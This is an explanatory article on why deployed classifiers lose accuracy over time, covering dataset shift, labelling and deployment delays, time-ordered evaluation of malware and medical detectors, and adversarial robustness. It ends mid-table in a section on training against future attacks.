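# How classifiers lose robustness in service, and the delay between training and field use

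## Why classifiers go out of date, and which delays matter

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Banks use classifiers to accept or refuse transactions, hospitals to flag suspicious mammograms, security companies to detect malicious software, and navies to find mines in sonar images. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, which are past inputs whose true class somebody has established, and then use it on new inputs. The classifier usually stays the same until somebody replaces it. Its error rate can rise in the meantime because the inputs change, as do the equipment that records them and the tactics of people trying to evade it. The old version also stays in use while people label new examples and train, check and install a replacement.

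### How a fixed program comes to make more mistakes

At the core of a classifier is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters (in a neural network, its weights). Training adjusts them until the function gives the wrong class as rarely as possible on the training examples. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as a probability of misclassification. Where inputs come in distinct kinds, it is a sum:

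$$\text{error rate} = \sum_x P(x)\; P(Y \neq f(x) \mid x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class that $f$ assigns to input $x$, and $Y$ is the true class. $P(x)$ is how common the input is, and the second factor is how often $f(x)$ is wrong for that input. Freezing the weights fixes $f$, but the probabilities still depend on where and when the classifier is used, so *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* treats performance as a property of the algorithm and the hospital together.

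The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the frequency of every combination of input and label. It is the product of $P(X)$, the frequency of each input, and $P(Y \mid X)$, the frequency of each label for a given input, and either of these can change.

Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give the example of a car detector whose training images all come from sunny days. Rain and snow change the images without changing what a car is. In an invented example, such a detector errs on 2% of clear images and 20% of rainy ones. Its error rate is 3.8% when one image in ten is rainy and 11% when half are. If the detector handled rain as well as sunshine, the same shift would not raise its error rate. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, a study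 of a transaction classifier at the bank BGL BNP Paribas, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues point out that covariate shift may or may not hurt performance.

Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, so the correct label for the same input may change. *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for the dataset-checking toolkit DataEval, gives the example of a new vehicle variant that resembles an existing class but belongs in another. A classifier trained on the old examples will mislabel the variant, and adding more of those examples will not help. Monitoring the inputs alone can miss concept drift. Their distribution can be exactly the same before and after the change, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes.

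Label shift is a change in how common each class is, $P(Y)$. It is easier to follow if the joint distribution is split the other way, into $P(Y)$ times $P(X \mid Y)$. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia detector that a clinic trains in August on X-rays from the previous year, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January the same detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer, so $P(X \mid Y)$ has not changed, but more patients have the disease. A patient with a given symptom is therefore more likely to have pneumonia. If 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients cough, Bayes' rule gives a coughing patient a 0.8% chance of having pneumonia at a prevalence of 0.1%, and about a 30% chance at a prevalence of 5%. A classifier that still assumes the August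 prevalence will underestimate the chance of pneumonia in doubtful cases.

Label shift thus changes $P(Y \mid X)$ as well, so the three categories of shift overlap. Label shift differs from concept drift in that each class still looks the way it did. Moreno-Torres and colleagues link the type of shift to the direction of cause. A disease produces its symptoms, so diagnosis is prone to label shift, whereas in their account of card fraud the customer's behaviour determines the label, so covariate shift is the natural case. They also thought that combined shifts were rarer than pure ones. Later work mostly contradicts this. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, report that changes in $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ occur together in many applications, and in DataEval's documentation all three shifts are expected at once.

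Papers in this literature define their terms differently, so it helps to check the definitions in each one. Lu and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, but *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists it as a name for changed $P(Y \mid X)$. The narrow sense of concept drift is more useful to whoever runs a system, because it identifies the case in which old labels have become wrong.

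### What exactly gets worse

The cough example also shows how much a score can change even if the classifier stays the same. A crude classifier could label every coughing patient a pneumonia case. This rule would score as follows at the two prevalences.

| Measure | Meaning | At 0.1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of all decisions that are right. | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| Recall | The share of true cases that the classifier finds. | 0.800 | 0.800 |
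| Precision | The share of the classifier's alarms that are true cases. | 0.008 | 0.296 |
| F1 | The harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low. | 0.016 | 0.432 |
| AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | The chance that a random true case scores higher than a random other case, with ties counting half. | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| MCC (Matthews correlation coefficient) | The correlation between predicted and true classes, from −1 to 1. | 0.074 | 0.446 |

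Recall and AUC hold steady because they depend only on what each class looks like. Precision rises 37-fold from August to January, so comparing the two months by F1 would suggest that the rule had greatly improved, even though it had not changed. Accuracy misleads in a different way, since a program that never diagnoses pneumonia would be 99.9% accurate in August but would find no patients with the disease.

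MCC uses all four cells of the table of right and wrong decisions, namely true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A classifier gains nothing on MCC by always choosing the common class, so MCC suits classes of unequal size. Simonetto and colleagues chose it for the bank's transactions, where a difference of 0.01 in MCC corresponded to about 3,000 transactions on average. But MCC still changes with the class frequencies, as the table shows.

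Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, of the patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk, about 20% should turn out to be ill. A model can rank patients very well and still state the wrong probabilities. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a related fault in Google's mammography system, which was run at two London screening services without affecting any woman's care. The team had set the cut-off, the score above which the system flags a mammogram, on data from 2016. In 2023 the system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older data, though this is a rough figure because the trial contained only 73 cancers. The system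 still ranked the women well, but the cut-off was too low. The researchers raised it after about two weeks, which brought the rates down to 6.7% and 10% without the need to retrain the model.

### Changed equipment and adapting opponents

Sometimes the instrument changes while the patients or vehicles stay the same. In the retrospective part of their work, Kelly and colleagues found that the system flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic machine. The two machines imaged different women, so differences between the women may explain part of the gap.

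Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, avoided this difficulty with ultrasound because they had measurements of the same 385 breast lesions under a manufacturer's old and new software. The software estimates a lesion's stiffness from the speed of a wave passing through it. The first reading averaged 2.95 metres per second under the old version and 4.80 under the new one, so a given reading had a different meaning after the update, although nothing about breast cancer had changed. The team had trained its models only on readings from the old software. On the new readings, the AUC of two of them rose, from 0.902 to 0.941 and from 0.872 to 0.934, while that of a third fell from 0.894 to 0.847. The manufacturer had designed the update to separate benign from malignant lesions better, which may explain the gains.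 Nobody could have predicted which model would get worse from the size of the change in the inputs. In pathology, *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* classes a new model of slide scanner as a major change that calls for comprehensive re-validation.

Classifiers can also go out of date because opponents work to defeat them. Moreno-Torres and colleagues name adversarial classification, in which somebody wants the classifier to fail, as a common setting for differences between training and deployment. Natural changes such as fog occur regardless of where a detector is weakest, but a malware author can keep altering a program until a version gets through. Robustness, the ability to keep performing when inputs differ from the training data, therefore needs two separate tests. One measures average performance under natural change, and the other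 measures performance on the worst input that an opponent can find with the means available. A good result on the first test gives little assurance about the second, and high accuracy on test data from the training period doesn't establish either kind of robustness.

### Sudden, seasonal or absent decline

Changes also differ in pace. *CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial drifting data, distinguishes four patterns. An abrupt drift happens in a single step. The change in consumer behaviour after the outbreak of COVID-19, an example in the survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023), was nearly abrupt. In a gradual drift, the old and new situations coexist for a while, for example when a hospital group replaces its scanners one site at a time. In an incremental drift, the data change slightly at every step, as when a sensor ages. In a recurring drift, an old situation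 returns, as pneumonia does every winter. A newer model is then not always better, because last winter's model may suit this winter better than one from the summer. According to Lu and colleagues, research on recurring drift concentrates on finding the past situation that best matches the present.

Performance also does not have to fall at all. Simonetto and colleagues trained a stand-in for the bank's classifier on the first 400,000 of about 1.09 million transactions spanning 5.6 years, and did not update it afterward. Its MCC was 0.56 on the first 20,000 transactions after training. It later moved between 0.52 and 0.61, peaked more than 340,000 transactions after training ended, and finished at 0.54. The final score was less than 0.02 below the first one, but nearly 0.07 below the peak.

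How much a classifier loses over time also depends on the task and the type of model. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) tested models on classifying the sex of American high-school seniors from yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, were right about 93% of the time on portraits from the period of their training data and lost about 14 percentage points on later years. A much simpler network lost the least, 7 points, but started at only 69%. A model can therefore be the most accurate at release and still lose the most accuracy afterwards. When the task was to sort scientific preprints by topic, most models lost about 3 points of AUC. The two tasks use different scores and cover different spans of time, so these figures do not show how much faster portrait classifiers go out of date than preprint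 classifiers.

### The timeline from input to replacement

How much a change in the world harms a classifier's performance depends partly on how old the model is when the change occurs. A model starts to age before it is trained, because its training data must first be labelled. The labelling delay is the time between the system classifying an input and somebody establishing its true label. This delay can be very long; Kelly and colleagues, for example, followed women for 39 months after a screen to learn which of them had cancers that the screen had missed.

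Once enough labels have come in, developers train a new model. Its training cutoff is the date on which the newest labelled input in its training data arrived, not the date on which that input was labelled. The model's age at each prediction is the time since that cutoff. Checks, approval and installation follow training, and the time they take is the deployment delay. The model then stays in service until a replacement takes over one retraining interval later.

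Simonetto and colleagues express the constraint in two inequalities. With a labelling delay $\delta_l$ and a deployment delay $\delta_d$, a model trained at time $t_j$ can learn from an input of time $t_i$ only if $t_i + \delta_l \le t_j$, and it can classify an input of time $t_k$ only if $t_j + \delta_d \le t_k$. Put together, they give

$$t_k - t_i \ge \delta_l + \delta_d$$

so every example that the model learned from is at least that much older than any input it classifies. The formula leaves out the time that training itself takes. Adding it gives the total delay, which is the age of the model on its first day in service. At the bank, where labelling typically took 10 days and deployment 28, training time was a minor item.

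Suppose the newest training input arrives on 1 March and its label on 31 March. Training ends on 5 April. Checks, approval and installation take another 35 days, so the model enters service on 10 May at an age of 70 days, counted from that newest input. If the retraining interval is 180 days, the replacement arrives on 6 November, when the old model is 250 days old. Replacing models more often would reduce the 250 days but not the 70, which only faster labelling, training or deployment can reduce. If the model detects pneumonia in a northern country, its newest examples come from the end of winter, but it is in use from May until early November.

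## Measuring how fast a classifier declines before releasing it

A model that enters service at an age of 70 days and leaves at 250 may decline very little in between, or it may become useless. To estimate which is more likely before releasing it, its developers can pick an earlier date, train a model on the examples that existed by then, and score it on examples from the months that followed, for which they now have labels.

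### Testing in date order

The developer sorts the labelled examples by the date each input arrived, picks a cutoff, say the end of 2022, and trains only on earlier inputs. Other choices that affect the model, such as its alarm threshold, must also be based only on data from before the cutoff. The developer then divides the later inputs into successive test periods, measures the unchanged model's performance in each, and plots the results against the model's age. Because one cutoff shows only one history, the developer repeats the test with several others. It also helps to leave a gap between the cutoff and the first test period equal to the expected total delay, because the real model will be at least that old when people use it.

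Many published evaluations use a random split instead. In ten-fold cross-validation, for example, the researcher shuffles the examples, divides them into ten parts, and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The training data then contain examples from every month of the test data. This matters a lot for malicious software, which comes in families of closely related programs. Shuffling usually puts at least one member of each family into the training data, and one may be enough for a classifier to recognise the rest. In service, a new family has no relatives in the training data, so cross-validation measures how well a classifier would do if nothing new appeared.

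*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two published malware detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin is a linear classifier that looks for features such as requested permissions and web addresses in an app's code, and MaMaDroid classifies apps by the pattern of calls between their functions. In cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, Drebin scored 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32.

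### Three constraints on a fair test

Pendlebury and colleagues set out three constraints that a test of this kind has to satisfy. The first is the time order just described. Every training example $s_i$ must be older than every test example $s_j$:

$$\text{time}(s_i) < \text{time}(s_j)$$

The second constraint is that the benign and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same stretch of time, and preferably the two classes in the training data should match in this way too. Researchers often collect the two classes from different sources, and one collection may be years older than the other. If the malicious apps all predate a certain Android function, a classifier can separate the classes by checking for that function, and so learn to tell old apps from new ones instead of malicious from benign. Mismatched periods can raise or lower the score, so researchers can't correct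 for them by marking it down a little. In the 2018 experiments, they raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77. In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study with data up to the end of 2018, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) found that they lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30.

The third constraint concerns class proportions. If $\delta$ is the share of malware in the test data and $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated share in the field, the test needs

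$$\delta \simeq \hat\sigma$$

Pendlebury and colleagues collected estimates of the share of Android apps that are malicious, which ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and settled on 10%. As in the pneumonia example, precision and F1 rise with the share of true cases. A version of Drebin trained mostly on malware had an F1 of 0.45 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.94 when 90% were. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from data in which 86% of the apps were malicious. Only the test data needs a realistic share of malware, so developers may train on whatever mixture works best.

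These constraints account for the dates of the apps but not the dates of their labels. Pendlebury and colleagues took their labels from antivirus engines, whose verdicts take about a year to settle, and stopped at 2016 partly for that reason. A developer training a detector at the end of 2014 would not have had settled verdicts on that autumn's apps. A stricter replay would use only the labels known on the simulated training date, which requires a record of when each label arrived. The team also left out apps that only one to three engines had flagged, about 13% of the full collection. A detector in service has to classify those doubtful apps too, and may do worse on them.

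### Area under time

A test over 24 months produces 24 scores, which makes it awkward to compare classifiers. Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a summary called area under time (AUT), the area under the curve of scores, scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} + \frac{s_2 + s_3}{2} + \dots + \frac{s_{N-1} + s_N}{2}\right)$$

Here $s_k$ is the score in test period $k$, for example F1, and $N$ is the number of periods. Each term in the brackets is the area of a trapezoid between two successive scores. Suppose a classifier has F1 scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 in five periods. The four trapezoids have areas of 0.85, 0.75, 0.675 and 0.625. These add up to 2.9, and dividing by 4 gives an AUT of 0.725.

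Over the 24 months of 2015 and 2016, AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used Drebin's features. These detectors date from the 2010s, so the figures reveal little about the products now on sale. The ranking is still instructive because it differs from the results of other tests. MaMaDroid had the highest F1 reported in the original papers, and Drebin and the neural network were about level in cross-validation on the new data.

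AUT measures average performance and ignores the direction of change. The five scores above would also give 0.725 in reverse order, as would a constant score of 0.725. A classifier that starts high and falls steeply can therefore have a better AUT than one that starts lower and holds steady. Someone who plans to keep a model for years would want to know which kind they have.

The result also depends on the length of the test. Over the first 24 months, the neural network had a higher AUT than Drebin, 0.64 to 0.61. When Kan and colleagues extended the test to 48 months with 259,230 apps, the network scored 0.49 and Drebin 0.50. They withdrew their earlier suggestion that deep learning ages better.

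An AUT for F1 can also hide a large change in the kind of mistakes a classifier makes. When Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin with malware making up 55% of the training data instead of about 10%, the 48-month AUT barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.51. Missed malicious apps fell from 13,251 to 10,409, but false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053. Separate curves for precision and recall would show the difference, and AUT can be computed for either.

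### Temporal drift matrices

A test from a single cutoff cannot separate the age of the model from the difficulty of the period. If F1 is low in March, the model may be too old for March's inputs, or March may have been hard for any model. With several cutoffs, the developer can arrange the scores in a temporal drift matrix, in which each row is a training cutoff and each column is a test period. Holzinger and Colletti write the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ as

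$$M_{ij} = \text{perf}(f_i, D_j)$$

where $f_i$ is the model trained on all data up to and including period $i$, and $D_j$ is the data of period $j$. On the diagonal, where $i = j$, they test on examples from the last training period that they kept out of training. An invented example for F1 follows.

| Trained up to the end of | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 |
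|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 2022 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 2023 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The first row shows how the 2021 model's F1 changes as it ages, falling from 0.90 to 0.70 in two years and then recovering to 0.76. Each column compares models on the same test data. In 2023 even the newest model reached only 0.83, so that year's data was hard for all the models, and the 2021 model was 0.13 behind. In 2024 the newest model reached 0.90 and the 2021 model was 0.14 behind, so the older model had fallen slightly further behind even though its own score rose.

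A comparison within a column is also closer to the decision an operator faces, since it estimates how much a newer model would gain on the same inputs. One weakness is that the models on the diagonal have an age of almost zero, which is impossible in the field because of the total delay. Another is that if each model trains on everything up to its cutoff, the newer models have more data as well as more recent data. To isolate the effect of age, a developer can train every model on a window of the same length, such as the 12 months before its cutoff.

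Holzinger and Colletti average the diagonal of the matrix, average all the cells to the right of it (the future cells), and call the difference decay. In the example, the averages are 0.885 and 0.79, so the decay is 0.095. They also draw a forgetting curve, which shows the average score at each gap between cutoff and test period. In the example, this is 0.885 at a gap of zero, 0.83 at one year, 0.75 at two and 0.76 at three, though the last figure comes from a single cell.

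*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source Python library for running this kind of test on health data. The library trains a model on each batch of data, which can be a period or a hospital, tests it on the other batches and draws the results as a heat map. It trains its own models, all based on decision trees, so the heat map shows how the data change and gives only a rough idea of how a hospital's actual classifier would decline.

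### Which models lose most, and why

Holzinger and Colletti's experiment with yearbook portraits is an unusually long test of this sort. It used 37,921 portraits in 104 yearly slices and trained each model with five different random seeds. Besides convolutional networks, the comparison covered four families of model:

- Multilayer perceptrons treat the image as a plain list of numbers.
- Residual networks are convolutional networks with added shortcuts between layers.
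- Vision transformers compare patches of the image with one another.
- Frozen encoders are large networks that other organisations had trained on other images. The researchers left them unchanged and trained only a final linear layer.

For each family, the table shows the range of results over all cutoffs and the average decay from two individual cutoffs. A negative decay means that performance improved.

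| Family | Accuracy on later years (%) | Decay, all cutoffs (points) | Decay from 1944 | Decay from 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptrons | 62.3–73.0 | 7.1–12.7 | 12.4 | −4.8 |
| Convolutional networks | 74.7–79.0 | 12.3–13.9 | 16.7 | −5.3 |
| Residual networks | 75.0–76.1 | 12.3–13.9 | 16.2 | −1.4 |
| Vision transformers | 60.3–66.1 | 8.0–10.1 | 20.3 | −5.9 |
| Frozen encoders | 57.9–70.6 | 7.9–10.4 | 21.4 | −4.4 |

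Holzinger and Colletti attribute the overall pattern to the features that each family learns. A convolutional network can pick out small details that separate the classes very well in the training years, but those details depend on fashion and photography and are the first to stop being useful. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the decisions fit this account. A convolutional network trained on portraits up to 1970 relied mainly on the area around the eyes, while a multilayer perceptron used the whole frame, including the background.

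The numbers support a weaker conclusion than theirs. The convolutional networks lost the most points but were still the most accurate on later years, so choosing a model for its low decay would have been a mistake. They also had more accuracy to lose, because guessing is right half the time in this task and all the models ended up close to that at the longest gaps. Measured as a share of their initial advantage over guessing, the accurate models declined no faster than the others. The large convolutional network started at about 93% and lost 13.7 points of its roughly 43-point advantage, or 32%. The smallest perceptron lost 7.1 of 19 points, or 37%, and the encoder with the lowest decay lost half of its advantage.

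The averages over all cutoffs give more weight to models trained on little data. An early cutoff has many later years to test on and a late cutoff has few, so about three quarters of the future cells belong to models from the first half of the period, which had the least training data. Some of the measured decay may therefore be due to small training sets. From the 1944 cutoff alone, frozen encoders lost more than convolutional networks, which reverses the overall order. Losses also varied with model size. The smallest perceptron lost only 7.1 points, but the two larger ones lost more than 12, almost as much as the convolutional networks, although perceptrons have no special ability to pick out local details. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of a model's design from that of its size.

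The results on their two text tasks were similar. In the first, a regression task, models predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. Recurrent networks, which read the words in order, were among the best at fitting the training period, but their error grew by up to 0.128, compared with 0.075 to 0.089 for simple networks that ignore word order. The best recurrent network still had a lower average error on later reviews (0.797) than the best simple network (0.834). In the second task, which used preprints, all the model families the researchers trained were about equally accurate and lost similarly small amounts of accuracy.

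There is more direct evidence about individual features from malware detection. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, analysed Drebin on the apps that Pendlebury and colleagues had collected. Drebin is linear, so its score for an app is a constant plus the weights of all the features present, and a score of zero or more means malware. The average score of malicious apps therefore changes over time at a rate of about

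$$\sum_j w_j m_j$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $m_j$ is the monthly change in the share of malicious apps that have it. A feature does damage only if it has a sizeable weight and its frequency is changing in the wrong direction. For example, Drebin had learned that a link to Google's home page suggests a benign app, with a weight of −0.437. The share of malicious apps containing the link was growing by 4.9 percentage points a month. The product is −0.021, so this one feature lowered the average malware score by 0.021 every month. Other features had strongly suggested malware and were disappearing from it.

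Out of 465,608 features, about 100 accounted for most of the decline. The average malware score dropped below zero after ten months, and recall fell from 76.4% at the start to 28.8% in month 16 before recovering to 45.3% in month 21. Angioni and colleagues then trained a new version that limited the weights of those 100 features to 0.2 in absolute value. Its recall started below 70% but stayed mostly between 50% and 60%, and was still 35.8% near the end. The new version started lower because it relied less on features that were useful at first. The team chose the limit and the number of features by hand and tried the method on one dataset, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other detectors. The analysis takes little compute for any linear classifier, and a developer can run it on the training data before release.

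### How common is decline?

A widely quoted figure is that 91% of models get worse over time. It comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, who combined 32 datasets with four types of model: a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They ran 20,000 simulated deployments, each with a random release date and a random age at testing. In every simulation the model trained on the year of data before its release. The team then divided its mean squared error at the later date by its error at release:

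$$E_{rel}(dT) = \frac{\text{MSE}(t_0 + dT)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}$$

Here $t_0$ is the release date and $dT$ is the model's age, so a ratio of 2 means the error has doubled since release. Plotting many of these ratios against age shows how the error typically changes and how much that change varies.

Some models got worse gradually, with occasional recoveries, a few held steady for years, and others failed suddenly. A neural network that predicted the weather in Basel was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear regression on the same data stayed accurate. Sometimes the median error changed little but the gap between good and bad cases widened, which a chart of the average would not have shown. Some errors also followed a yearly cycle, even when models were predicting flight delays and hospital waits less than an hour ahead. When the weather network was trained on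 three months of data instead of a full year, its error varied more with the seasons. Release dates in a replay should therefore cover every season.

Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs of dataset and model, but this is not the share of deployed classifiers that decline. None of the four models was a classifier. They all predicted numbers, such as a temperature or a share price. A random forest that does this predicts averages of values from its training data, so it cannot predict a share price above the highest one it has seen, and its error must grow if the price keeps rising. Classifiers do not have this problem because they choose from a fixed list. The researchers also picked the datasets themselves, and 26 of the 32 came from American airports or the shares of large American companies, which tend to move together. They never updated the simulated models, although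 many real models receive updates. The paper gives no threshold for how much worse a model had to get to count as degraded.

The true share could still be higher or lower than 91%. Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with abrupt changes, which real systems encounter. They conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data cannot fully explain, because different models aged differently on the same data. But the expected error of a model with fixed parameters can rise only if the inputs, or their relation to the correct answers, have changed. A safer reading is that data can look stable on a chart and still change in ways that harm one model but not another.

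### Reading a decline rate off the curve

The simplest way to estimate a decline rate is to divide the difference between the scores at two ages by the time between them. The two ages should be when the model will enter and leave service, because the curves are seldom straight. The F1 scores in the AUT example fell by 0.075 per period on average, but by 0.10 in each of the first two steps and 0.05 in each of the last two. Someone who planned to replace the model after two periods and used the average would underestimate the loss by a quarter.

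Drebin's longer record shows that a short test can mislead. Kan and colleagues calculated its AUT for each quarter of the 48 months. The first three values were 0.75, 0.74 and 0.74, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that the detector hardly aged. AUT then fell to 0.62 and 0.50 in the next two quarters. It was down to 0.31 in the ninth quarter, rose to 0.55 in the fifteenth and was 0.14 in the last. No single rate describes these changes, and a test supports claims only about the ages it covered.

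Some of the change in a classifier's measured performance from one period to the next is chance. Pendlebury and colleagues had about 350 malicious apps in an average month. If a detector finds 60% of them, the 95% margin of error on its recall is about 5 percentage points. In a month with only 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, the margin is about 10 points, and recall could differ by 13 points between two such months without any real change. Rarer classes need longer test periods to keep the margin small, but longer periods make sudden drops harder to detect.

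Using more cutoffs helps less than one might expect. Models trained up to January and up to February share almost all their training data and are tested on the same later months, so one unusual summer affects both. Thirty monthly cutoffs in a three-year record are closer to a handful of independent trials. Reporting the range is therefore more honest than quoting a narrow margin around the average. In the invented matrix, a one-year-old model was 0.07, 0.06 and 0.03 behind a fresh one in three successive years, so a fair summary would be that a year-old model was between 0.03 and 0.07 behind.

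Vela and colleagues also used a measure that suits safety decisions. For each model age, they calculated the share of simulated deployments in which the error was still less than double its starting value. The equivalent for a classifier is the share of training cutoffs from which recall stayed above a required minimum until a given age. This share shows how often a model of that age would have been unacceptable, which an average cannot show. Anyone who uses a decline rate to set a retraining interval needs this share as well as the average.

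Even a well-measured rate describes only the changes that took place during the test. In the portrait experiment, convolutional networks trained up to 1944 lost 16.7 points on later years, and those trained up to 1978 gained 5.3. A developer in 1978 who extrapolated from the earlier record would have predicted a loss instead of a gain. Past data also can't show the effect of a scanner that the hospital has not yet bought, or of attackers who will change their methods after studying the new detector. If a replay shows that a type of model declines badly under familiar conditions, that is a good reason not to release it. A flat curve is weaker evidence in favor of release, because it may only mean that conditions changed little during the test years.

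## Measuring decline when opponents adapt to the classifier

To estimate how accurate a classifier will remain when opponents study it, researchers attack it themselves before release. For each test input, they search within stated limits for an alteration that makes the classifier wrong. An input altered to cause a mistake is called an adversarial example, and the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right despite the search is its robust accuracy.

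### Why the score at release goes out of date

*Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a robustness test as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender trains a model for a particular attack space, the set of altered versions that the attacker may substitute for an input. The attacker then looks for the version in that set that does the most damage. For images, a common attack space contains every version whose pixel values lie within a fixed distance of the original. The score holds only for the attack space tested, and a real attacker can choose another. In an earlier benchmark of a wide range of attacks, which the paper cites, the best defence had a robust accuracy of 3.3% against the worst of them.

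Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, to withstand one type of attack. The network classified 91.2% of unaltered photographs correctly and 69.7% under that attack. Its accuracy was 2.1% against slight spatial distortions, which were absent from its training, and 1.2% when the attacker could use whichever of four attack types worked on a given photograph. A developer who knew only the original attack would have recorded a robust accuracy of 69.7% at release, then had to correct it to 1.2% after learning of the other three. Monitoring ordinary inputs would not have revealed the problem, because neither the network nor the photographs would have changed in between.

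Worst-case accuracy at time $t$ can be written as

$$A(t) = \Pr\big(f(a(x)) = y \ \text{ for every attack } a \in K(t)\big)$$

where $a(x)$ is the altered version of input $x$, $y$ is its true class, and $K(t)$ is the set of attacks that the defender knows about. This set only grows, because nobody can un-invent an attack. For a fixed classifier, $A(t)$ can therefore stay level or fall, but it cannot recover as scores under natural change sometimes do. The error rate in the field can still recover if attackers stop using a method that works.

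### Continual adaptive robustness

If new attacks keep appearing, a defender needs a way to update the model as well as a good score at release. The two papers by Dai and co-workers call this goal continual adaptive robustness. Attack types appear one after another, and after each discovery the defender has a grace period $\Delta t$ in which to restore protection. The quantity to keep low is the average loss under the worst known attack:

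$$\mathcal{L}(f,t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a \in K(t)} \ell\big(f(a(x)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, this is $1 - A(t)$. The defender sets two limits, with $0 < \delta_{\text{known}} < \delta_{\text{unknown}}$. The loss must stay below $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ while any attack is newer than $\Delta t$, and below $\delta_{\text{known}}$ at all other times. For example, a defender might accept a 10% error rate in normal times and 30% for 14 days after each discovery. To meet both limits, the model needs some protection against attacks that nobody has described yet, and the defender needs a fast way to add more after each discovery.

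The grace period begins when the defender discovers the attack, which may be long after attackers start using it. Suppose they start on 1 June and the defender notices on 20 June. With a 14-day grace period, the model can be exposed for 33 days without breaking the rule. The grace period also has to cover checks and installation, not just training. At the bank described earlier, deployment alone took 28 days, so no training method could meet a 14-day limit.

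The definition also assumes that the defender learns how a new attack works, for example because a research group publishes it. The 2024 paper defines a harder problem, adversarial resilience, in which the defender sees only the altered inputs that arrive in service. Most operators of fraud or malware detectors are closer to this second situation.

### Training for attacks that come later

One way to pursue the goal is to retrain from scratch on every known attack whenever a new one appears, but this is slow. Another is to train once for general protection and never update, which leaves the model weak against many attacks. Dai and colleagues chose a middle course. They trained a network on adversarial examples of the known attack (adversarial training), and when a new attack appeared they trained it further for a tenth as many passes through the data (fine-tuning). At both stages they added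 a penalty to the training objective:

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i) \rVert_2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of raw class scores the network gives input $x$, $C(x_i)$ is the set of permitted alterations of training example $x_i$, $m$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large if an attacker can move the scores far from those of the original input.

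The justification for the penalty is a theorem that limits the gap between the network's losses under any two attacks. The gap is at most a constant times the sum of the average distances that each attack can move the scores, plus a term for sampling error. Reducing those distances lowers this limit, but the developer cannot directly reduce the distance for a new attack before the attack is known. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try the penalty but does not guarantee protection against future attacks, so the case for the penalty depends on the experiments. These are the CIFAR-10 results before any fine-tuning, as percentages of photographs classified correctly.

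| Initial training | Unaltered | Attack used in training | Spatial distortion | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
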